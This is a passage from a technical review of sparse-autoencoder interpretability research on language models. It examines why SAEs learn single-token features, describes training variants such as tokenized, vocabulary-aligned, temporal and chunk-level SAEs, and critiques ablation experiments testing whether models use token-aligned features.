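They conclude that prevalence in middle layers doesn't depend on the activation rule. But the counts for six of the eight SAEs are close to the detector's maximum, so their similarity mostly reflects that limit. A Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 features confirms this, since the detector selects 654 of them, one short of its maximum for that SAE.

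Only the Gated and P-Anneal SAEs fall clearly below the maximum. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, and P-Anneal changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training. In both, about 60 per cent of the features with the largest gaps fail the detector's other tests. These two SAEs do differ from the other six, but the activation rule may not be the cause.

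Karvonen and colleagues trained each type of SAE at several sparsity levels. They advise comparing types across a range of levels because many measures depend strongly on sparsity. Cho and colleagues report one SAE of each type and don't give its sparsity. A better test of whether the activation rule matters would be to count all features with a cosine above a fixed value, at several matched sparsity levels.

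### The wrong number of active features

The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* show what happens to decoder directions when an SAE has too few or too many active features. The smaller model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40 per cent of the time, so two are present on average. One feature, $f_0$, is positively correlated with the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs, in which the average number of active features can be fractional. With an average of 2, the SAE recovered all five directions. With 1.8, each of the other four directions gained a component of $f_0$, even though training started from the correct solution. When $f_0$ was negatively correlated with the other features, this component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the directions didn't mix.

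The proof explains only part of this. All strengths in the proof are positive, so it always predicts a tilt towards the excluded feature, even without any correlation. The decoder bias is a more likely explanation for the negative case, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the proof covers that too. The SAEs in the experiment have this bias, unlike those in the proof. It can supply the average leftover content at every position, so a feature has to correct only for the difference from that average. If $f_0$ appears with a feature less often than usual, the correction is negative.

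The larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with 11 active features recovered them all. With 5, every direction mixed features together, while with 18 many were still correct. At 5 active features, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, as researchers usually do, would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. An SAE that started with too few active features, going from 2 to 11 during training, kept many incorrect directions, but one that went from 20 to 11 recovered.

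Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that uses only the decoder:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

$c_{\text{dec}}$ is the average pairwise cosine that Cho and colleagues use to measure clustering, except that opposite signs don't cancel. If many features gain a component in the same direction, they become more similar and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. For example, two perpendicular features that each tilt 10 degrees towards a third direction, perpendicular to both, end up with a cosine of 0.03. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest when k is at or near the true number of active features.

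On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at about 200 active features for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. In the language models tested, the best scores for detecting known concepts from a few features came at around 200 active features, just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply at low sparsity levels. Most public SAEs have fewer than 100. The res-jb SAEs average 12 to 71, and every SAE in the layer 1 experiment has 100 or fewer, though nobody has estimated the right number for those layers.

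JumpReLU and BatchTopK behave similarly with few active features, but JumpReLU does much better with many, probably because it can set a separate threshold for each feature. With BatchTopK at 750 active features, some features seemed to become more specific and others more mixed, which suggests a single limit can be too loose for some features and too tight for others.

$c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, its curve is nearly flat over a wide range. Decoder directions can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to mixing, such as the component that token embeddings share, so comparisons make sense only within one layer. The right number of active features also depends on the dictionary, and was about 7.6 instead of 11 for an SAE with only 25 features, trained on the larger toy model.

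A low limit may be misleading about token features, because an SAE can look most token-like at a sparsity where its features match other concepts less well. Gao and colleagues tried to explain features by short token patterns, such as a word or a phrase with some positions left open, and this worked best for SAEs with many features of which few were active. They also tested how well the best single feature detected a known concept, and those scores improved as k rose, becoming worse only at large values.

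### Features near the cutoff

Raising k lowers the sensitivity of rare features, according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained top-k SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, and measured sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase. For rare features, which they define as active 0.5 to 5 per cent of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Width made almost no difference.

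They attribute this to activations lying closer together further down the ranking, where a small change can reorder them. In the "Manhattan" example, the gap between the last active feature and the first excluded one is 2 at k = 2 but only 0.1 at k = 4. The gap was below 0.01 for 10 per cent of inputs at k = 32 and 54 per cent at k = 128. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94 per cent became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it.

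Huang and colleagues then added a training loss for features that are active on a text, which keeps them ranked above their nearest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On new texts, the loss raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 with little effect on reconstruction, but it didn't help on Gemma 2 9B. The share of inputs with a tiny gap at the cutoff stayed the same, so a tiny gap doesn't by itself determine how many features drop out.

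The test doesn't transfer easily to single-token features. A paraphrase often replaces the word, and a token feature should then become inactive. Huang and colleagues also average the activations over all positions in a text before applying the SAE, so they don't measure competition at a single token. Their rare features are also active far more often than a feature for "Manhattan", which is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens in GPT-2 small.

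A larger k adds weakly active features, which drop out easily and lower average reliability, but strongly active features don't necessarily become less reliable. In the worked example, the "Manhattan" feature is 4 above the first excluded activation at k = 2 and 5.1 above it at k = 4, so it is harder to displace at k = 4.

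## Training experiments that build the vocabulary into the autoencoder

Changing k or the activation rule affects how features compete, but the SAE still has to learn the vocabulary from its training data. Dooms and Wilhelm instead supplied the vocabulary in advance. If an SAE learns token features because common tokens dominate its loss, handling each token separately should free those features to represent other things.

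### A learned vector for every token

Their design, the tokenized SAE, adds a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $t$ is the current token, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The SAE adds the same vector at the same strength at every "Manhattan" token. It looks this vector up in a table, without an encoder, because the token is already known. The ordinary features still receive the whole activation, but they have to reconstruct only what the table leaves out.

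A commenter on the forum version suggested subtracting the table's vector before encoding as well. Dooms and Wilhelm had already trained SAEs whose encoders did not use the token directions, and found these SAEs harder to interpret. A feature for "Golden Gate Bridge" is normally active on each of the three words in that context, but without the token directions it tended not to be active on all three.

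Each vector in the table starts as the activation that the language model produces for the token when only the start-of-text marker precedes it. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so it also reconstructs part of the token at the start of training. Dooms and Wilhelm balance the two by scaling the table by a factor $\alpha$ and the encoder by $1 - \alpha$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ worked well throughout. The table also needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher, because training updates a vector only when its token occurs.

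The prompt used to produce these starting vectors matters. In many models, activations at the first position of a text are unusually large and hardly depend on the token there, so a token with nothing before it gives a poor starting vector. In a later comparison of six prompts on GPT-2, every two-token prompt led to a lower reconstruction error than the token alone. Even a control prompt that left out the token produced activations more similar to those in ordinary text than the token alone did. Some of the similarity between a token's activations in isolation and in context must therefore come from what all activations in a layer share.

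On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25 per cent fewer active features. In layers 5 to 11, they reached the final loss of an ordinary top-k SAE six to ten times as fast, typically about eight. Part of this speed probably comes from initialization, since their token lookup table starts with the model's own activations, while an ordinary dictionary starts with random directions.

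The table below shows how much next-token loss rises in Pythia 1.4B, with k = 50, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Layer | Top-k | Tokenized top-k | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The relative benefit shrinks with depth, as expected if later activations depend less on the current token. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to finish training, although the ordinary ones showed no sign of catching up.

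### What the other features learn

With the table in place, fewer than 5 per cent of features were strongly active on any isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm also took the text that activated each feature most and checked how many of its final tokens it took to reactivate the feature. In tokenized SAEs, more features needed at least three.

They then scored 20 features from each SAE for complexity, without knowing which SAE a feature came from. The scale runs from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics. Adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU. However, the res-jb features scored 2.5 without a table, so some of the improvement may reflect weak baselines.

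Most of the remaining features are still local. Among the first 25 features of a tokenized top-k SAE, only one responds to an overall theme, movie plots. Others respond to pairs such as "found that", to parts of words, or to units of measurement after a number. This fits the frequency argument, because common pairs are the most repetitive part of the data left once the table has accounted for single tokens.

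Training changes the table's vectors only modestly (their median cosine with the isolated-token activations is 0.91), but it makes them much better at identifying tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm took the activation at the end of 128-token prompts and looked for the closest of the 50,257 vectors. The closest vector belonged to the correct token 98 per cent of the time in layer 5 and 88 per cent in layer 10. Using the isolated-token activations instead gave 35 to 77 per cent. The current token is therefore easy to read from the residual stream in these layers of GPT-2, even after a long context.

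### Whether the gain comes from size

The same commenter objected that the table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000, and that any SAE might improve with that many extra vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a tokenized SAE with eight features per dimension of GPT-2 small still beats an ordinary SAE with 64 per dimension.

The tokenized SAE and the ordinary one are fairly evenly matched. The tokenized SAE has 56,401 directions (6,144 features and 50,257 table vectors), and the ordinary one has 49,152. The tokenized SAE has fewer parameters, about 48 million compared with 75 million, because table vectors have no encoder directions.

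The comparison leaves some doubt because the larger SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster at the end. The commenter proposed training both SAEs for 300 million tokens, with k lower by one for the tokenized SAE because its table vector acts as an extra active feature. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that this would be a fair test. Even then, the table would receive the token's identity directly, while an ordinary encoder has to infer it from the activation.

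Ordinary SAEs also learn part of the table by themselves. About a quarter of the features in the 49,152-feature SAE had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.9 with one of the table's vectors, and the share was as high as 66 per cent in smaller SAEs.

### Freezing the decoder to the vocabulary

The lookup table adds token vectors to an otherwise free dictionary. Zhang and colleagues tested a hard-tied decoder, whose only directions are the token embeddings. They compared it with a standard SAE and with VASAE, which pulls decoder directions towards the embeddings without fixing them there. All three have one feature per vocabulary token, with at most 32 active at a time. The table shows averages over layers.

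| Language model | SAE | Variance explained | Next-token loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Standard | 0.965 | 4.18 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2 small | Hard-tied | −0.434 | 14.64 | −0.606 |
| GPT-2 small | VASAE | 0.965 | 4.17 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 0.931 | 3.55 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard-tied | −0.021 | 11.46 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VASAE | 0.931 | 3.55 | 0.906 |

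Variance explained is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Loss recovered is 1 with the original activations and 0 when they are replaced with zeros. With the hard-tied decoder, GPT-2's predictions are worse than assigning every token the same probability, which would give a loss of 10.8.

One reason for the failure is that feature activations can't be negative, so the SAE can add embeddings but not subtract them. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 1.6), a multiple of (0, 1). Without subtraction, the best reconstruction of (0, 1) is (0.48, 0.64), with a squared error of 0.36, and the best reconstruction of (−1, 0) is the zero vector.

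GPT-2's embeddings similarly share a common direction, with an average cosine of 0.27 between them. If 32 embeddings of equal length all had that cosine with one another, their sum would have a cosine of about 0.96 with the mean embedding. Adding more embeddings therefore mostly strengthens their shared component, but the transformer blocks also add information about position and context, which may point in other directions.

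The hard-tied decoder also has no bias, so it has to build the average activation out of embeddings. If $\mu$ is the average activation and $V$ is the variance around it, an SAE that outputs only zeros has an explained variance of $-\lVert \mu \rVert^2 / V$. Explained variance can therefore be well below zero just because the average activation is large.

Fixed directions can do much better than this. Korznikov and colleagues froze a decoder at random directions and still explained 57 per cent of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE had a bias and five times as many active features, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Random vectors also have the advantage of pointing in all directions. Adding a bias to the hard-tied decoder, and then allowing negative activations, would show how much each restriction matters.

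The hard-tied SAE's one success was in several GPT-2 layers, where it was better than the learned dictionaries at preserving which token has the highest logit under direct unembedding. This is plausible because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so a sum of embeddings can give the right token the highest logit while misrepresenting much of the information later layers use.

### Pulling features towards tokens

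VASAE leaves the decoder free to learn but rewards each direction for being close to some token embedding. To raise the average nearest-token score, Zhang and colleagues subtract it from the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, $m$ the number of features and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull. Training recomputes the nearest embedding as a feature's direction moves, so the feature's token is not assigned in advance and can change.

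Differentiating the cosine shows how the pull works. If $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{d}_i$ are the nearest embedding and the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $s_i$ is their cosine, the second term moves $d_i$ along

$$\frac{\lambda}{m \lVert d_i \rVert}\,(\hat{w} - s_i \hat{d}_i)$$

This vector is perpendicular to $d_i$, so it rotates $d_i$ towards the embedding, and it shrinks to zero as the two line up. It doesn't depend on whether the feature is ever active.

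Increasing $\lambda$ hardly changes reconstruction. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, raising it from 0 to 0.005 lowers the variance explained from 0.9938 to 0.9937. Yet even with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, 89 to 94 per cent of features in layers 0 to 10 have a nearest-token score of at least 0.8, whereas no feature of the standard SAE does. In the last layer the share is 68.5 per cent.

Llama-3.1-8B needs a pull 50 times as strong. This may partly be because Zhang and colleagues applied the second term only once every 50 training steps for this model, to save computation. At that strength, 92.8 per cent of features in layer 0 pass the threshold. The share is lower in layer 15, and the method largely fails in layer 31, the last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method works best where the residual stream is still close to the embeddings. Llama's untied embeddings may add to the problem, because its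 last layer has to produce vectors that suit the unembedding, while Zhang and colleagues used only the input embeddings as targets.

### Alignment at no cost

If nearly every feature can align with a token without any loss of reconstruction, either the features were already close to token directions or many different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. The standard SAE's low scores are evidence against the first explanation, and several details of the results support the second.

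The alignment rate counts every feature in the dictionary, including any that never activate. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of inactive features, but it could be large. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of an SAE's features can stop activating if training includes no method for reviving them. Only the pull towards the vocabulary acts on an inactive feature's decoder direction, so nothing prevents that direction from moving all the way to an embedding.

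The features that don't align with tokens could also do most of the reconstruction. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, there are roughly 3,000 to 5,500 of them, or four to seven times the dimensions of the residual stream. That is enough for a reasonable SAE, and SAEBench includes some with about 4,000 features. If the aligned features did most of the reconstruction instead, they would probably have some of the same problems as the hard-tied decoder.

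The distribution of names points the same way. In GPT-2 small, the aligned features are named after only 53 to 56 per cent of the vocabulary, so many share a name. If $r$ is the number of aligned features per vocabulary token and each feature drew its token at random, the expected coverage would be

$$1 - e^{-r}$$

This gives 59 to 61 per cent for GPT-2, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues found. The 119,016 aligned features in layer 0 of Llama would be expected to cover about 77,550 of the 128,256 tokens, and they cover 77,371.

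If reconstruction determined the names, common tokens would probably attract many features and rare ones few, which would lower the coverage. Coverage this close to chance suggests that most features rotated from their random starting direction to the nearest embedding, but only indirectly, because other distributions of names could give the same coverage.

Some aligned features are clearly in use. For a sentence about Nicole Kidman and an award, the active ones include features named "awarded", "winner" and "praise". But these examples don't show how much of the reconstruction aligned features account for, which could be measured by keeping only those features and computing the variance explained. A useful control would be to pull features towards a randomly rotated copy of the embedding matrix, which has the same internal geometry but no relation to the model's tokens. If 90 per cent of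 features aligned with the rotated copy without hurting the autoencoder's performance, the original result would be weak evidence of a link to tokens.

Cho and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.67 in GPT-2 small. This is lower than most VASAE scores but tells us more about the features, because training did not reward a high cosine and they selected the features by what activates them.

### Rewarding features that outlast a token

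Other researchers have changed the training loss to discourage token features. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the word changes. They set aside 20 per cent of the features as high-level and require these to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A second loss compares neighbouring positions:

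$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\cos(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $h_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of high-level feature activations at position $t$ of text $i$, and the full loss adds the same term with the two positions swapped. The loss is low when these activations resemble those at the previous position of the same text more than those from other texts. A high-level feature that is active only on "Manhattan" makes the activations at neighbouring positions less alike, so training discourages it. This loss does not apply to the other 80 per cent of features.

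On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for BatchTopK. Bhalla and colleagues then used simple classifiers to predict an exam question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech from the feature activations. The Temporal SAE did better than BatchTopK on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The result for subject is more informative than the result for question, because the training loss rewards something close to identifying the question.

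The dictionary still contains features that track single words. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply feature activations change between neighbouring positions, relative to the change in the residual stream. The score was 0.10 for the high-level features and 0.15 for the others, but 0.13 for the whole dictionary, the same as for BatchTopK. The loss seems to sort features into two groups more than it reduces how much activations change from token to token.

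Bhalla and colleagues argue that token features are common because of how researchers train SAEs, not because language models represent little else. Their results support this, since two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well with noticeably different kinds of features. The share of token features in a dictionary is therefore a poor measure of how much of the language model's activity concerns tokens.

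### Encoding passages instead of tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, go further and give the SAE the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. In a 128-token chunk, whatever is specific to one occurrence of a word shrinks to 1/128 of its original length, while anything present at every position keeps its full length. They trained three versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base:

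- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model processes separately.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using half of its features for the prediction.

For Cross-Chunk, if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two averages and $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output, the main loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\right)$$

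Copying a word from one chunk is useful only if the word also helps predict the next chunk, so shared topics become more useful than exact wording.

To count high-level features, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature qualified if at least six of the texts shared a concept and no rule about wording or format was enough to explain the pattern. Of the sampled features, 34.8 per cent qualified for Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2 per cent for BatchTopK and 16.8 per cent for a Temporal SAE trained on the same data.

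The Temporal SAE's low figure is surprising given the results of Bhalla and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that the sample covers the whole dictionary, most of which is free to track tokens. This does not fully explain the figure, because the share would have been about 20 per cent or more if every feature in the high-level fifth had passed. The two studies also used different language models and numbers of active features, so the loss may work less well in the newer setting.

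Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the Temporal SAE. This test again resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, which was to predict one passage of a document from another.

Ma and colleagues had found that supposed reasoning features relied on cue words such as "wait". To test for this reliance, Wang and colleagues chose one backtracking feature from each SAE and had a language model rewrite passages to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 per cent of the rewritten passages, while the BatchTopK and Temporal features detected fewer than 5 per cent.

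The rewriting also removed words that had activated the two token-level SAEs, but it didn't target the triggers of the chunk-level SAEs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level baselines. The test confirms that the token-level features depend on particular words, but it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of SAE. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

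Chunk-level SAEs also lose the detail that makes token features easy to study. Mean-Chunk explains 93.8 per cent of the variance in chunk averages, but this figure does not measure how well it would reconstruct the activation at a single word. It can suggest that a passage is about housing costs, but it cannot show at which word the language model began to represent that topic.

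## Ablation: does the model use token-aligned features?

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations with very different numbers of token features, so finding a token feature doesn't show that the language model uses it. Ablation tests this more directly by deleting a feature while the model runs and measuring what changes.

### Deleting one feature

Cho and colleagues use zero-ablation. For a "Manhattan" feature with decoder direction $d$, it works as follows:

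1. The model processes a text, and the SAE computes the feature's activation $f$ at a position where it is active, such as "Manhattan" in "Rents in Manhattan rose".
2. The experimenter subtracts $f d$ from the residual stream at that position and layer.
3. The remaining layers process the altered vector.
4. The experimenter compares the final logit of the feature's token $t$ with its value in the normal run:

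$$\Delta = \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}}(t) - \text{logit}_{\text{normal}}(t)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the feature was raising the token's logit. Cho and colleagues average $\Delta$ over every position where the feature is active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, and leave out features with fewer than five such positions.

Step 2 leaves the rest of the activation in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction in both runs and delete the feature in only one. With either method, the two runs differ by a single feature. Comparing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

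Step 4 uses the logit of the token the feature stands for, but the logits at that position are scores for the next word. The experiment therefore measures how much less likely the model becomes to write "Manhattan" straight after "Manhattan". This is seldom the right continuation, so lowering its logit may leave the prediction of "rose" unchanged or even improve it. If later layers use the feature to identify the current word, deleting it should matter more for words that often come next, such as "apartment", and the test can miss this. When the test does find an effect, it shows that the feature influences the output, but not that the model predicts worse without it.

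### Many significant layers, mostly small effects

Cho and colleagues ran this test across the full depth of five language models, using two sets of SAEs for two of the models. In each layer, they compared the single-token features their weight-based detector found with other features from the same SAE that had similar average activations. Deleting the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. Their correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false positives among these significant results to 5 per cent, or about nine of the 178.

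| Language model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median change, single-token features | Median change, controls | Rank "recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 | 91% |
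| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 | 96% |

The number of significant layers is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about 0.24 per cent, while −0.374 lowers them by 31 per cent. Yet the result is significant in almost every layer of both models. The test checks only whether single-token features tend to have more negative changes than the controls, and the controls' changes are so close to zero that a tiny effect is enough.

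In Gemma 2 2B, a minority of features have much larger effects than the median, mainly in late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, substantial effects are common, with 70 per cent of features changing the logit by more than 0.1 when deleted.

Differences in activation don't explain the results. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues divided the features into four groups by activation and found that single-token features had a larger effect than the controls even in the lowest group. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token feature always has the larger effect, the advantage over the controls was 0.27 to 0.43 in the lowest group and 0.69 to 0.83 in the highest.

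### Depth and word type

In the Gemma models, the effect of ablation on the token's logit grows with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean change is 13 times as large in the last quarter of layers as in the first with Gemma Scope, and 30 times with BatchTopK. In Gemma 3 1B, it is only three to four times as large. The effect also tends to grow with depth in Gemma 2 9B (rank correlation 0.81), but the first two layers have mean changes of about −0.2, which no later layer matches until layer 20.

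The trend is different in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean change is −0.006 in layer 0 and −1.83 in layer 1, the largest in the model. It then stays between about −0.4 and −1 until layer 22 and shrinks to −0.11 by layer 30. The detector probably causes much of this difference between the models. It can find late features that promote a token in Gemma, which has tied embeddings, but it misses many of them in Llama. Cho and colleagues present growth with depth as a general pattern, but their evidence comes from Gemma.

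The result for Llama's layer 1 is some of the best evidence that a model uses token-aligned directions. In Llama, a direction close to a token's input embedding has no built-in link to that token's logit, so the fall of 1.83 probably comes from later layers that use the token's identity.

Cho and colleagues also measured how much each deletion disturbs the logit lens for the token in later layers. The total disturbance was 4 to 16 times as large for deletions in the first quarter of layers as for those in the last. Much of this difference may arise because early deletions have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about three. If the total is a sum over later layers, it would be about seven times as large for early deletions even if every deletion disturbed each later layer equally.

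The effect on the logit also varies by word type. Across 26,594 features from all six models in the survey, the mean change was −0.52 for numbers, −0.22 for function words, −0.07 for proper nouns, −0.06 for content nouns and −0.03 for abbreviations. Numbers may show the largest change because a digit can easily follow the same digit, so the current token is a plausible next token. But the averages combine all models and layers, so a word type will also show a large mean change if its features are concentrated in models or layers where effects are large. The differences between word types have a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷², yet word type accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ranks.

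### Why the rank recovers while the logit falls

Cho and colleagues call Llama Scope's features locally redundant because the token's rank "recovers" after 96 to 98 per cent of deletions, compared with 62 to 71 per cent in four of the five Gemma combinations. Yet deletion lowers the logit most in Llama-3.1-8B. Both results can be true because they were measured at different places in the model.

Cho and colleagues measure recovery by applying the logit lens right after deleting a feature, at the same layer. They count the feature as recovered if the token's average rank is at most twice what it was before. This threshold is always at least 5, so that tiny shifts near the top don't count. Because the measurement comes before any later layer can compensate, a high recovery rate means that the rank hardly moved in the first place. The change in logit is instead measured at the end of the model,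 so the effect of a deletion in layer 1 of Llama can grow over 30 more layers.

Doubling is also a lenient limit for a token with a poor rank. Llama's unembedding matrix is separate from its embedding matrix, so an early activation that contains the embedding of "Manhattan" needn't give "Manhattan" a high score under the logit lens. Suppose the token ranks 20,000th among Llama's 128,256 tokens, and the logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If its logit falls by 0.374, the token drops to about 26,000th and still counts as recovered. Its logit would have to fall by slightly more than 1 for the token to reach 40,000th. A token that starts below 64,128th place can't fail the test. In Gemma, tied embeddings can put the current token near the top in early layers, where a drop from 3rd to 12th counts as a failure. However, a token in first place can keep its rank despite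 a large fall in its logit.

A feature with a high recovery rate can have almost no effect on the output or, by the final layer, a large one. DeepSeek's SAEs belong to the same family as Llama's and have almost the same recovery rate, but their median change in logit is about 120 times smaller. The control features, which barely affect the token, recover at least 99.96 per cent of the time.

Deleting one feature may have little effect if others carry the same information, so testing for redundancy requires deleting several together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found this kind of redundancy in Qwen3-1.7B among three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Pushing the activations away from any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but pushing against all three at the same strength replaced some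 content words with placeholders. By a strict check, this happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount, so the size of the distortion doesn't explain the damage. A similar test in Llama Scope would be to delete all the features that are active on one token.

Deleting several features together can also show how much a model depends on features that aren't tied to any token. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a task in which each prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words. When they deleted nine features that were active across nearly all the prompts, whatever the words, accuracy fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Deleting nine other features that were similarly active left accuracy at 94 per cent on average.

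### Could geometry alone explain the effect?

Cho and colleagues select features for being close to a token's embedding, and then measure that same token's logit. In a model with tied embeddings, this makes the result partly predictable. If $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector and $r$ is the factor by which the final normalisation shrinks the residual stream, the direct effect of a deletion is roughly

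$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} \approx -\frac{f\,(d \cdot u_t)}{r}$$

With tied embeddings, $u_t$ is the embedding that the detector used, so $d \cdot u_t$ is positive for every selected feature, and ablating the feature always directly lowers the token's logit. An arbitrary direction with the same cosine would have the same direct effect. The controls in the main experiment don't rule out that the cosine alone explains the drop, since most are presumably close to perpendicular to the token.

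Cho and colleagues therefore looked for controls whose cosine with the token's embedding was within 0.02 of the single-token feature's own. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the median feature had between zero and two matches among about 16,000 candidates, depending on the layer. In the four layers of Llama they examined, the median was zero. Where a feature had fewer than five matches, they used the five nearest features instead. The median gap in cosine was then 0.18 for Gemma Scope and 0.51 for Llama Scope.

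| Language model | Layer | Mean change, single-token features | Mean change, nearest controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
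| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 | 0.013 |

The single-token features have a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine comparisons, but the controls for Llama are poorly matched. In layer 1, the single-token features have a median cosine of 0.65 with their token, so a control with a cosine 0.51 lower would have a cosine of only 0.14. The controls in that layer still have about 70 per cent of the single-token features' effect, so much of the fall is not unique to the features that the detector selects. Some of the controls may represent the same token in other ways, for example in particular contexts.

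The evidence from Gemma is better because 315 controls across the five layers fell within 0.02 of their feature's cosine. Their median change was +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token features. Among 2,950 control deletions, a higher cosine wasn't associated with a larger fall in the logit. Alignment alone therefore seems to have little effect in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison of medians is still uneven because it includes all 590 single-token features, even those without a closely matched control.

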